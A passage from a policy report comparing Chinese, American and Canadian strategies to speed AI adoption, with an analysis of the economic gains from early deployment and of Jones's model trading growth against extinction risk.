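Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute lists several of the plan's practical provisions in the DigiChina essays. The state will buy computing services and encourage companies to lease computing power, which should lower computing costs for small firms. It will also set up national bases where companies can test AI applications, and it will share the risk of some investments. The plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. Banks are also lending more. Loans to small and medium technology companies had reached 3.63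 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and some big banks were aiming for about 30% growth in lending to innovative firms.

According to Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, many of China's scientific advances come from state universities and institutes, whose researchers have little contact with the companies that could use their work. Money may not fix this weakness. The new plan repeats the previous one's call for companies to lead innovation and gives it a whole chapter, which Murphy takes as an admission that the problem is getting worse. He also finds the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

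### Where the Chinese method can fail

The easiest way to meet an AI target is to relabel an existing project. The United States Studies Centre notes that Chinese factories, hospitals and energy companies already had AI projects under way before AI Plus. A factory that has used cameras for years to find faulty parts can report those cameras as part of the initiative. Futian's 70 "digital employees" show how easily a local government can count ordinary tools to produce a figure it can report.

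Duplicated investment costs more. Schaefer wrote that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digital targets and national performance indicators. They often ignored whether the local grid could supply the power, whether the buildings suited AI, and whether anyone wanted the computing. The new Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure and gives Beijing more say over where it is built. It also continues work on a national network that would send computing jobs to underused data centres. Central planners are therefore working to use capacity that earlier targets encouraged.

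This episode is the best evidence of how AI Plus could go wrong, because the same local governments now have new goals. A chatbot that an agency installed to meet a target, and that few people use, leaves behind much less than a data centre, which can still gain customers later.

China's record gives some reason to expect real results from its AI plans. The United States Studies Centre judges that Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, largely succeeded in advanced rail equipment, electric vehicles and renewable power, with more mixed results in aviation and chips. Industrial policy can build an industry even when it wastes a lot of money. But that plan was for manufacturing, and electric car production and sales are easy to count. It is much harder for the central government to tell whether an AI agent has made an office work better.

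### The American AI Action Plan

In *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the government's AI website, the White House presents American AI strategy as "a race to achieve global dominance". It assumes, without arguing the point, that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. An ecosystem includes users as well as inventors, so on this view a hospital that adopts AI helps the country win the race.

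The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* has three pillars: faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power plants, and international diplomacy and security. Much of it concerns deregulation and permits. The plan argues that the main obstacle to adoption is now slow uptake by large, established organisations rather than the supply of models or tools. It proposes a "try-first" culture across American industry.

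The plan blames slow uptake in fields like health care on complex regulation, distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. If that is right, some kinds of assurance would speed adoption. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic tool sooner if a trusted body has tested it. The plan therefore calls for national standards in health care, energy and farming, and for tests of how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks.

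Its firmest instructions are to federal agencies, over which the president has the most authority. Agencies are to make sure, as far as practicable, that every employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model has access to one and is trained to use it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, is to run a "toolbox" from which any agency can choose among several models. Under other measures, agencies would lend each other AI specialists and share successful tools.

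The Defense Department has stronger orders. It must list the tasks it most wants to automate and, once AI can do one of them, switch to the AI version permanently as soon as practicable. It must also work with the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far the United States and its rivals have adopted AI for national security, and adjust its programmes in response. An assessment that showed a rival ahead would give officials an argument for moving faster, whatever their own tests showed.

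Experts often cannot explain why a frontier model gave a particular answer, and the White House acknowledges in the same document that this makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan calls for research to make them more understandable and controllable. It also calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively", without making adoption depend on progress in that research.

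The plan did not take effect by itself, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients. CSET stressed in its analysis that the plan's main ideas were proposals, limited to what federal agencies can do, although Trump signed three executive orders at the launch to carry some of them out. The plan made the council of agencies' chief AI officers the main place to coordinate adoption. That council had begun under a Biden order that Trump cancelled, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, could not establish at the time whether it was still active.

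### What agencies had done a year later

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) divides the plan into 103 recommendations and checks each against public evidence up to 27 August 2026. It found that agencies had completed 7 and partly carried out 54, and that work was in progress on 9. It could not verify the status of the other 33. Some of these may have gone ahead in private, such as the comparisons of military adoption, which are unlikely to be public.

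"Completed" here means only that an agency had produced the public document or programme the plan asked for. The Wilson Center found most progress where one department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing something, and least where the work needed construction, money from Congress, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. The Commerce Department, for example, had received 78 applications to its programme for exporting American AI but had not yet named any package for priority support. The government had also not created the market in computing power that the plan proposed for small companies and researchers.

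Adoption inside government went better than most of the plan. The GSA negotiated access to commercial models for agencies and opened USAi, a platform where they can try chatbots, coding tools and document summaries. USAi is free for agencies, according to GovCIO's *One Year Later*. An agency that once needed months to buy a chatbot can now start with one that another part of government has arranged. There is less evidence that agencies choose AI tools well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies, including the GSA itself, were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they had bought.

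Government testing of AI has also grown. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of several Chinese models, one of them with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center could not determine whether agencies use these results when deciding what to buy. If they do not, the government will have expanded its ability to test AI without connecting that work to deployment.

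In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged that by July 2026 the White House had also departed from the plan in dealing with security weaknesses, and that this had unsettled the market. For example, temporary limits on the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models slowed deployment, which the president's strategy was meant to speed up.

### The Genesis Mission

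The largest new programme to follow the plan is the Genesis Mission for science. On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, to lead it. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. To do this, the department is building one platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory equipment, scientific data and AI models. The order also covers robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments.

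The White House order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of them, if funding was available. In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The deadline for the demonstration was 21 August. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that officials showed the platform on 22 July, after several delays, but in a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. A recording is weak evidence that a system works, though people from the laboratories confirmed that they had built parts of the platform.

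The platform could speed up adoption because a scientist in the programme signs in once, picks a model and starts work, with "no waiting on procurement", according to the video. University teams can otherwise face separate, slow processes for buying access to a frontier model and getting time on a supercomputer.

The department has also paid researchers to take part. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). A competition for another $293 million opened in March 2026 and drew more than 5,000 applications, of which about one in 18 succeeded. Twelve larger awards in October, worth $159 million, brought the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The projects include a digital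 model of an experimental fusion machine and a system for running particle accelerators autonomously. An AI that controls an accelerator needs far more testing than one that searches the scientific literature, so the programme's effect on early deployment will vary widely between projects.

It is harder to tell how much of the money is new. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Companies and other partners have promised over $800 million more, but that sum includes computing credits, access to models and expertise as well as cash (Department of Energy, 2026). Critics quoted in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) find the mission hard to reconcile with cuts at federal science agencies. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, has rejected reports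 that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the critics are right, AI will reach some laboratories sooner because other research gets less money.

Gil wants Congress to provide more money for research and to put Genesis into law, because a later president could cancel an executive order. He meets the 17 laboratory directors every week to check progress. When he told FedScoop that "every week matters," the department was still working out how to measure success. Doubling scientific productivity is no easier to verify than 70% penetration, because researchers disagree on how to measure scientific output.

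### The two strategies compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | An "intelligent" economy and society by 2035 | Global dominance in AI |
| Who must act | Every province and ministry, with the NDRC coordinating | Federal agencies |
| Numerical targets | Over 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, plus counts of agents, datasets and companies in manufacturing | None for adoption in the Action Plan; Genesis aims to double research productivity in a decade |
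| Money | No total in the AI Plus opinions; support comes through public purchasing, bank loans and local subsidies | No budget in the Action Plan; agencies have committed over $5 billion to Genesis |
| Officials who move slowly | No stated penalty, but ratings against targets affect promotion | No stated penalty; Genesis laboratory directors report weekly |

The two countries' stated goals are more similar than they seem. Chorzempa notes that the Chinese plan also uses the phrase "fierce international competition" and military metaphors for technology, and that both governments want AI to spread quickly. He thinks they differ mainly in the role of the state. Washington tries to remove what it sees as barriers, while Beijing also organises the supply of chips, data and computing power.

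In practice, the more important difference between Chinese and American orders to adopt AI is whom they reach. A Chinese province can press local companies, state-owned firms, hospitals and schools to adopt it at the same time. An American agency can give its own staff a chatbot but cannot make a private hospital buy one. Chinese orders therefore reach many more potential users, but they also pass through many more people who have reason to exaggerate the results.

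American officials face little formal risk for being slow. The Action Plan sets no penalty, and an ignored recommendation may simply be among the 33 that the Wilson Center could not verify. The firmest sanction in federal AI policy restrains adoption, since M-25-21 tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations. These would embarrass slow agencies, but if the reports counted only programmes and documents, agencies could satisfy them by producing those, as many have done under the plan so far.

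### Whether either strategy has changed the pace

Researchers could tell whether a strategy sped up deployment by comparing similar places or companies that it affected at different times. Most of the available evidence is weaker, and much of it concerns things that were happening anyway.

The timing is evidence against a large effect from China's August 2025 opinions on AI Plus, because cities and provinces had rushed to install DeepSeek's model about six months earlier. Leaders had first announced AI Plus in 2024, so officials may already have known that Beijing would approve. But the model's release more simply explains why so many of them moved in the same few weeks.

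The evidence is better that Chinese policy has changed which products companies use. Zhipu's work on domestic chips followed the funding, and Alibaba's cloud business has built clusters of its own chips that serve over 400 clients. This does not show that customers adopted AI sooner. If the favoured chips are worse than foreign ones, the policy could slow adoption. Sun considers it an open question whether the technical choices behind the subsidies are sound.

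Driverless taxis are a clearer example of the Chinese state speeding up deployment. By March 2026 they operated in more than 20 Chinese cities, while only six American cities allowed commercial service, although the American company Waymo had started experimenting years earlier. In the DigiChina essays, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, attributes China's lead to officials who opened test zones and rewrote the rules on liability and insurance. A driverless taxi cannot legally carry passengers until a government permits it, so when service starts depends on that permission. Most office software needs no such permission, so the state can do less to speed up its adoption.

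In the United States, the best evidence is the Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform. The department chose when to open it, bought the models and ordered its staff to use them. Many of the 1.7 million people who had tried it by September 2026 would probably have got similar tools within a few years anyway, as office workers elsewhere did, but it is very unlikely that so many would have had them within nine months without the order. How much the Action Plan contributed is less certain, because the department had its own reasons to want the platform.

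Evidence of an effect on the wider American economy is much weaker. Several of the plan's tools for private companies did not exist a year later, and the $5 billion committed to Genesis is under 2% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The winning research teams got access to the Genesis platform only in the summer of 2026, too recently to compare their work with that of the thousands of rejected applicants. Such a comparison would be unusually informative because both groups wanted to use AI but only one received government help.

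## The economic reasons for deploying early

Governments promote AI mainly because they expect it to raise output. Many also hope that it will make up for an ageing workforce, cut the cost of public services and bring in more tax. A country would still get most of these benefits if it deployed AI a year later, so the economic case for early deployment depends on what the country would lose in the meantime. Economists' estimates of that loss differ more than twentyfold.

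### How much growth AI could add

The best-known cautious estimate comes from Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, treats the economy as a large set of tasks, such as writing a letter or checking an invoice, some of which AI makes cheaper. A result called Hulten's theorem then gives the gain for the whole economy:

*productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks*

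Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He multiplied the share of tasks AI would affect, about 4.6% when weighted by their share of the economy, by an average cost saving of 14.4% on those tasks. An earlier draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discusses, put the total gain at 0.71%. Acemoglu thinks even these figures may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, while much other work depends on context and has no clear right answer.

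Other economists have made similar calculations with different inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers in which each year of progress in frontier models cut task time by 8%. Using that trend in Acemoglu's framework gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. This is probably too optimistic for a whole economy, because it assumes that time savings in an experiment carry over to real offices, where people also wait for meetings and approvals.

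Acemoglu's formula counts savings on existing tasks, so it also leaves out faster research and the value of any new drugs or better batteries that result. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this is the most important omission, since even modest changes in how scientists work could double productivity growth. The objection has become stronger since 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, as one sign that AI is already speeding up research.

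The table converts five estimates to a yearly rate and applies each to a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States'. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). The Goldman Sachs estimate of 7% over ten years is for the whole world. Walsh presents it alongside Acemoglu's in *A new look at the economics of AI*. The estimates do not all measure exactly the same thing, so only the large differences between them matter.

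| Estimate | Gain per year | One year's gain on $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07% | about $20 billion |
| CBO | 0.1% | $30 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.7% | about $200 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7% | about $210 billion |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 1.8% | about $550 billion |

Some people expect much faster growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the economy grows by at least 30% a year by the end of the decade.

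The main argument against such growth is that production has weak links. If a job is half writing and half meeting clients, software that makes the writing instant can at most double what the worker gets done, because the meetings take as long as before. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, might raise GDP by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the simulations explodes, but not until about 2060.

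Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. AI's recent results in mathematics support the view that cognitive work will be automated quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about building sites, care homes and planning permission, which may be the weak links that limit growth.

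Current data cannot settle the argument. US labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder rose by only 0.07%. Carollo and colleagues also find that the pickup mostly began before generative AI, and that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. AI has probably added little to productivity so far, but its effect could still grow a lot if companies use it more.

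### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose a country with a $30 trillion economy delays all its use of new AI by a year. In the first year, it loses about $20 billion of output if AI would have added 0.07% a year, or $450 billion if AI would have added 1.5%.

The loss recurs each year because the country stays a year behind until the gains run out. If the gains last ten years, the delay costs about $210 billion on the cautious forecast and $4.5 trillion on the optimistic one, ignoring other growth and interest. Waiting might also lower the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower that chance by more than 2.1 percentage points on the cautious forecast and more than 45 points on the optimistic one. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore make opposite decisions because they expect different economic gains.

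Real delays are usually much smaller. The White House order of June 2026, for example, shortened a proposed review of new models by 60 days. Under the optimistic forecast, keeping those 60 days would cost about $74 billion a year, but only if everything AI adds to the economy depended on the one model under review. In practice, companies would keep using the previous model, which is often nearly as good, so the cost would be a small fraction of that. People who argue about the cost of slowing AI tend to confuse a longer test of one system with a delay to the whole technology.

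US government growth forecasts differ. The White House budget office expected growth of about 3% a year over the next few years, while CBO expected about 1.8%, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. Tax and trade policy also affect these forecasts, so the gap does not reflect differing views of AI alone. But the Trump administration's case for lower interest rates relies heavily on an AI productivity boost, according to Kitco, and officials who expect that boost will see delaying deployment as economically costly.

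### Ageing workforces

An economy grows when it has more workers or when each worker produces more. If a country's workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year, output per worker must rise by 0.5% a year to keep total output from falling. AI would provide about a seventh of that increase by Acemoglu's estimate, while a gain of 1.5% a year would be three times the required increase.

Ageing also raises public spending. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that spending on Social Security pensions and the main federal health programmes will grow from 11.2% of US GDP in 2026 to 12.6% in 2036. It also projects that slow growth of the labour supply will offset some of the gain from AI.

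Aging populations give governments a good reason to want AI but little reason to rush it, because aging happens over decades and can be predicted long in advance. Much of the extra work it creates is also physical, such as nursing and home care, where a better language model helps less than in office work.

### Cheaper public services

Britain has published one of the largest estimates of the potential economic gains. The government's *State of digital government review* estimated in January 2025 that fully digitising public services could produce savings and productivity benefits of more than £45 billion a year, which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called a "jackpot". That is equal to 4–7% of public spending.

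The £45 billion figure covers much more than AI. About £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving people to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. Officials scaled up an earlier analysis of central government, the health service and the police to cover the whole public sector. Laura Gilbert, a former head of AI in government, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess".

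The government gave no date for the savings. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether official forecasts included them, the Treasury called them a long-term potential benefit and left the judgement to the independent budget forecaster, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). If the savings arrived evenly over ten years, a one-year delay would cost about £4.5 billion a year, a tenth of the headline number. The delay would cost less if some of the benefit never became cash. The British trials of an office assistant, for example, found time savings but no robust evidence of higher productivity.

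Past experience with digital strategies is another reason to doubt the promised savings. *Digital transformation in government* (2023), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted 11 government-wide digital strategies in 25 years, all aimed at problems like inefficiency and old computer systems. The savings from AI may be real, but officials who have promised them have a reason to start projects before they know which ones work.

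### Tax revenue and jobs

Growth is especially attractive to a government in debt. CBO (2026) expects US federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, and attributes much of the increase in deficits to interest payments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told other finance ministers that economic growth was the only way out of high debt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?* If AI brought that growth, Congress could avoid some tax rises and spending cuts.

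A difference of 0.1 percentage points in yearly productivity growth changes US deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CSIS analysis. A government that has budgeted for growth from AI will have to borrow more if AI arrives late or raises productivity less than expected.

Even so, AI is unlikely to fix the American deficit. The Yale Budget Lab modelled a scenario in which the economy grows rapidly, at 3.3% a year, while workers' share of national income falls. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher in that scenario, against an expected deficit of $2.2 trillion. The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their share, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's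 debt?* Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, argues that even the optimists forecast less growth than the government needs.

Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) is more hopeful, finding that a productivity surge could cut the annual deficit by the equivalent of $2.2 trillion by 2036, to about 2% of GDP. But Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, explains that side effects could erase more than half of this reduction. For example, better medicine would leave perhaps 3 million more people of retirement age by 2036, which would raise pension costs. An economist writing in the Washington Examiner calculates that higher interest rates and health costs would more than cancel the extra tax revenue.

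AI could also reduce the wages that governments tax. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in about 82% of US federal revenue in CBO's 2026 figures, and corporate income tax only 7%. Some individual income tax falls on investments, but most comes from pay. If a company replaces staff with software, income moves from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes less. Investment in AI can also reduce revenue at first, because companies deduct its cost from their taxable income, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. A government hoping for more revenue in its next budget may therefore not get it, even if AI succeeds.

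Job losses would also raise government spending. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes scenarios in which a productivity surge without mass unemployment makes US debt level off as a share of the economy. With major job losses and public support for the unemployed, the budget still improves in these scenarios, but by less. Unemployment also hurts a government at elections long before any modeled budget benefit arrives, so it may be a stronger political reason than lost revenue to slow deployment.

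This pressure mostly concerns the future. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on American jobs so far, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. The uncertainty is a reason to prepare rather than simply wait. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines support for laid-off workers and changes to how the state taxes or owns capital. A government with such policies in place could adopt AI faster and with less harm to its people.

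### The investment boom

A government can come to depend on AI spending before AI makes anybody more productive. American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects total investment of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the United States spent at the height of its canal, railway or motorway building.

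Harvard economist Jason Furman said that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He cautioned that without AI, the economy would have had some growth from other sources, partly because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

In November 2026 Furman estimated that the data centre buildout had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% in total by the third quarter of that year. The estimate used a large model of the economy that the Federal Reserve uses. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of the increase went on imports, mainly computers and chips, which don't add to American output.

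The rise in share prices had a similar effect. People who own shares feel richer and spend more, as Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute explains. Together the two raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both went into reverse, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the next, which is far from a recession. Furman stresses that these estimates come from only one model, and a crash could do more damage if it spread through the banks.

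The political interest may be larger than the economic one, because the gains go to a few companies and places. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out in 2022. *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits* (Webster, 2026) reports that a surge in tax from AI-related companies has hidden a lasting gap between the state's revenue and its spending. A state in that position has a reason to avoid anything that could end the boom.

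Borrowing gives companies more reason to deploy early. Five of the largest technology companies are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which Van Nieuwerburgh expects to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, and they increasingly rely on leases, loans and outside investors. A company spending spare cash can wait six months for its product to earn money, but one with large debts may not be able to, and it will tell the government if it can't.

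There is little direct evidence that governments have shortened safety tests to protect the boom. In the summer of 2026, the US government temporarily restricted the strongest models even though this unsettled the market. Investors mainly care about long-term profits, which a serious accident could hurt more than a few weeks of testing would.

### How much risk the growth is worth

Money lost through delay is harder to compare with human extinction than with an ordinary accident. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) addresses the comparison with extinction by imagining a planner who wants to maximise everyone's expected welfare and can choose how many years to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

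The planner should continue for as long as the growth is worth more than the lives at risk. Let *g* be the extra growth, *δ* the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The planner continues while

*δ × v < g*, or in other words while *v < g/δ*.

Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and economists commonly value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v*, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, *g/δ* is 10. Because this is greater than *v*, the planner starts using the AI. As people get richer, *v* rises, and the planner stops using the AI once *v* reaches 10.

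How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare can never rise above a certain level, however rich people become.

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
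|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The results are also very sensitive to the risk. At 2% a year instead of 1%, *g/δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never turn the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Nobody knows the true risk well enough to tell these cases apart, so a government can't use the model to decide what to do, but the model shows what the decision depends on.

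In a second version, society faces the risk once, when it adopts the AI, and the growth then continues forever. With *γ* at 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. Even infinite consumption straight away would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The best economic argument for taking large risks with AI therefore rests on medical progress, and it holds only if AI would extend life that much.

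Smaller growth gains justify much less risk. With the same equation and *γ* at 2, an extra 1.5 points of growth a year would justify a one-time risk of about 2.1%. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points would justify about 0.13%, or roughly 1 in 760. A government that uses a cautious growth forecast cannot consistently accept the level of risk that Jones derives for extremely fast growth.

These limits also assume that the planner must either accept the risk or give up the AI for good. If research can make the AI safer, waiting may be better than either, as Jones acknowledges. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to the model, and in its corrected calculations pausing is the best choice under some assumptions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year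 on reducing the danger is justified in most of the cases considered. In a $30 trillion economy, 1% is $300 billion a year, which is far more than a year's delay costs under the cautious forecast but less than it costs under the optimistic one.

Weak links in the economy are a further reason not to hurry. Most tasks must be automated before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large benefits may come late and some of the risks early.

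However, the model has only one decision-maker. A government that expects a rival to run the dangerous AI anyway cannot avoid all of the risk by holding back.

### Whether it pays to be first

In Acemoglu's formula, a country gains by using AI in many tasks, and the gain is the same even if other countries did so earlier. History also suggests that wide use matters most. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with all the later improvements to their machines.

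Late adopters may also pay less for AI. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If prices fall at the same rate, a task that costs $90 in computing today will cost $30 next year. A late adopter can also copy the projects that succeeded elsewhere and skip the ones that failed.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, make it even easier to catch up. Chinese local governments adopted DeepSeek within weeks of its release without developing anything themselves. In a March 2026 poll, fewer than 6% of US consumers who use AI chose open models, and use by US businesses was similarly low. But open models' share has grown quickly on services that help heavy users find the cheapest model, which suggests more customers could switch if the leading companies charged too much.

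Being first matters more to a country that wants to sell AI than to one that only wants to use it. Its companies can win customers and profits before their rivals do, and its government can tax those profits. Companies that use AI also need time to reorganise their work, so if a country starts late, its companies may finish reorganising late. But they can learn a lot from low-risk uses such as drafting and coding. A country can pursue both benefits without having hospitals or benefits offices use systems before anyone has tested them properly.

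A one-year delay would matter much more under explosive growth. If two equal countries follow the same path a year apart, the follower's economy is about 2.4% smaller than the leader's when annual growth is 2.5%, but 23% smaller when it is 30%. A government that expects such explosive growth has a much stronger economic reason to be first. It also has more reason to be careful because, as Jones points out, AI that could transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival.

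## Why countries without leading AI companies also push adoption

Canada has no company that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic at the frontier, but on 4 June 2026 its government published a strategy to have 60% of businesses using AI by 2034. Much of the strategy concerns who will own the computers and models those businesses use. Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" if Canada kept depending on technology it does not own, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Fortune (2026) counts Canada among the "middle powers" trying to build sovereign AI, along with France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

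### What a dependent country can lose

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it, as Anthropic's foreign customers did when the US government restricted two models in June 2026. An office that had built a service on one of those models would have had to switch the service to another model quickly or shut it down.

Dependence also weakens a government in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. After Amazon closed its warehouses in Quebec in January 2025, the Canadian government said it would review its business with the company. Officials concluded they had limited leverage because Amazon was the government's second-largest supplier of cloud computing (Smith, 2026, *U.S. cites Canada's cloud sovereignty push as a trade irritant*).

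Dependence costs money too. US sales to the EU of services delivered over a network, such as cloud computing, software and advertising, rose from $113 billion in 2015 to $251 billion in 2025, according to the Canadian Shield Institute's *Europe Wants Digital Sovereignty; Trade Data Reveals Deepening Digital Dependence* (2026). Canada also loses companies, as nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups end up with headquarters abroad, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

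These fears can give a government reason to promote the use of AI, because domestic suppliers need customers. A data-centre developer can't borrow enough to build until buyers have committed, and a model company needs income to improve its product. But if Canadian businesses adopt American AI, Canada becomes more dependent, and a business that has trained its staff on an American system and connected it to its records would have to redo much of that work to switch. A government that wants a domestic AI industry therefore has reason to create demand for it early, and to be one of its first customers.

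### Canada's targets

The 12% baseline is the share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. In survey responses, 14.5% of businesses planned to do so by mid-2026. Reaching 60% by 2034 would take an increase of more than 5 percentage points a year, about twice what businesses were planning.

Canada's target may be easier to meet than it looks, because the government words it more loosely than the baseline. The target is that 60% of businesses "will have adopted AI tools" by 2034, and nearly half the owners of small and medium businesses have already experimented with generative AI. If officials count every business where someone uses a chatbot, Canada may already be most of the way to 60%.

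The government also hopes for a 3% increase in GDP, which it equates to nearly C$200 billion. But Canada's economy is a little over C$3 trillion, so 3% of it is about C$100 billion a year. The larger figure may be a total over several years, but the government gives neither a date nor an explanation. It forecasts that AI would raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year even without the strategy. With a workforce of constant size, that would add 3% to GDP in ten years at the low end and in under three at the high end, so reaching the goal would not show that the strategy had worked.

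Foreign ownership does not seem to hold most businesses back. Among firms that don't use AI, 78% say they don't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. An international survey ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for AI training and literacy. The Government of Canada calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints", and it is funding free training and regional agencies that help firms find a use for AI.

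### Build, partner, then buy

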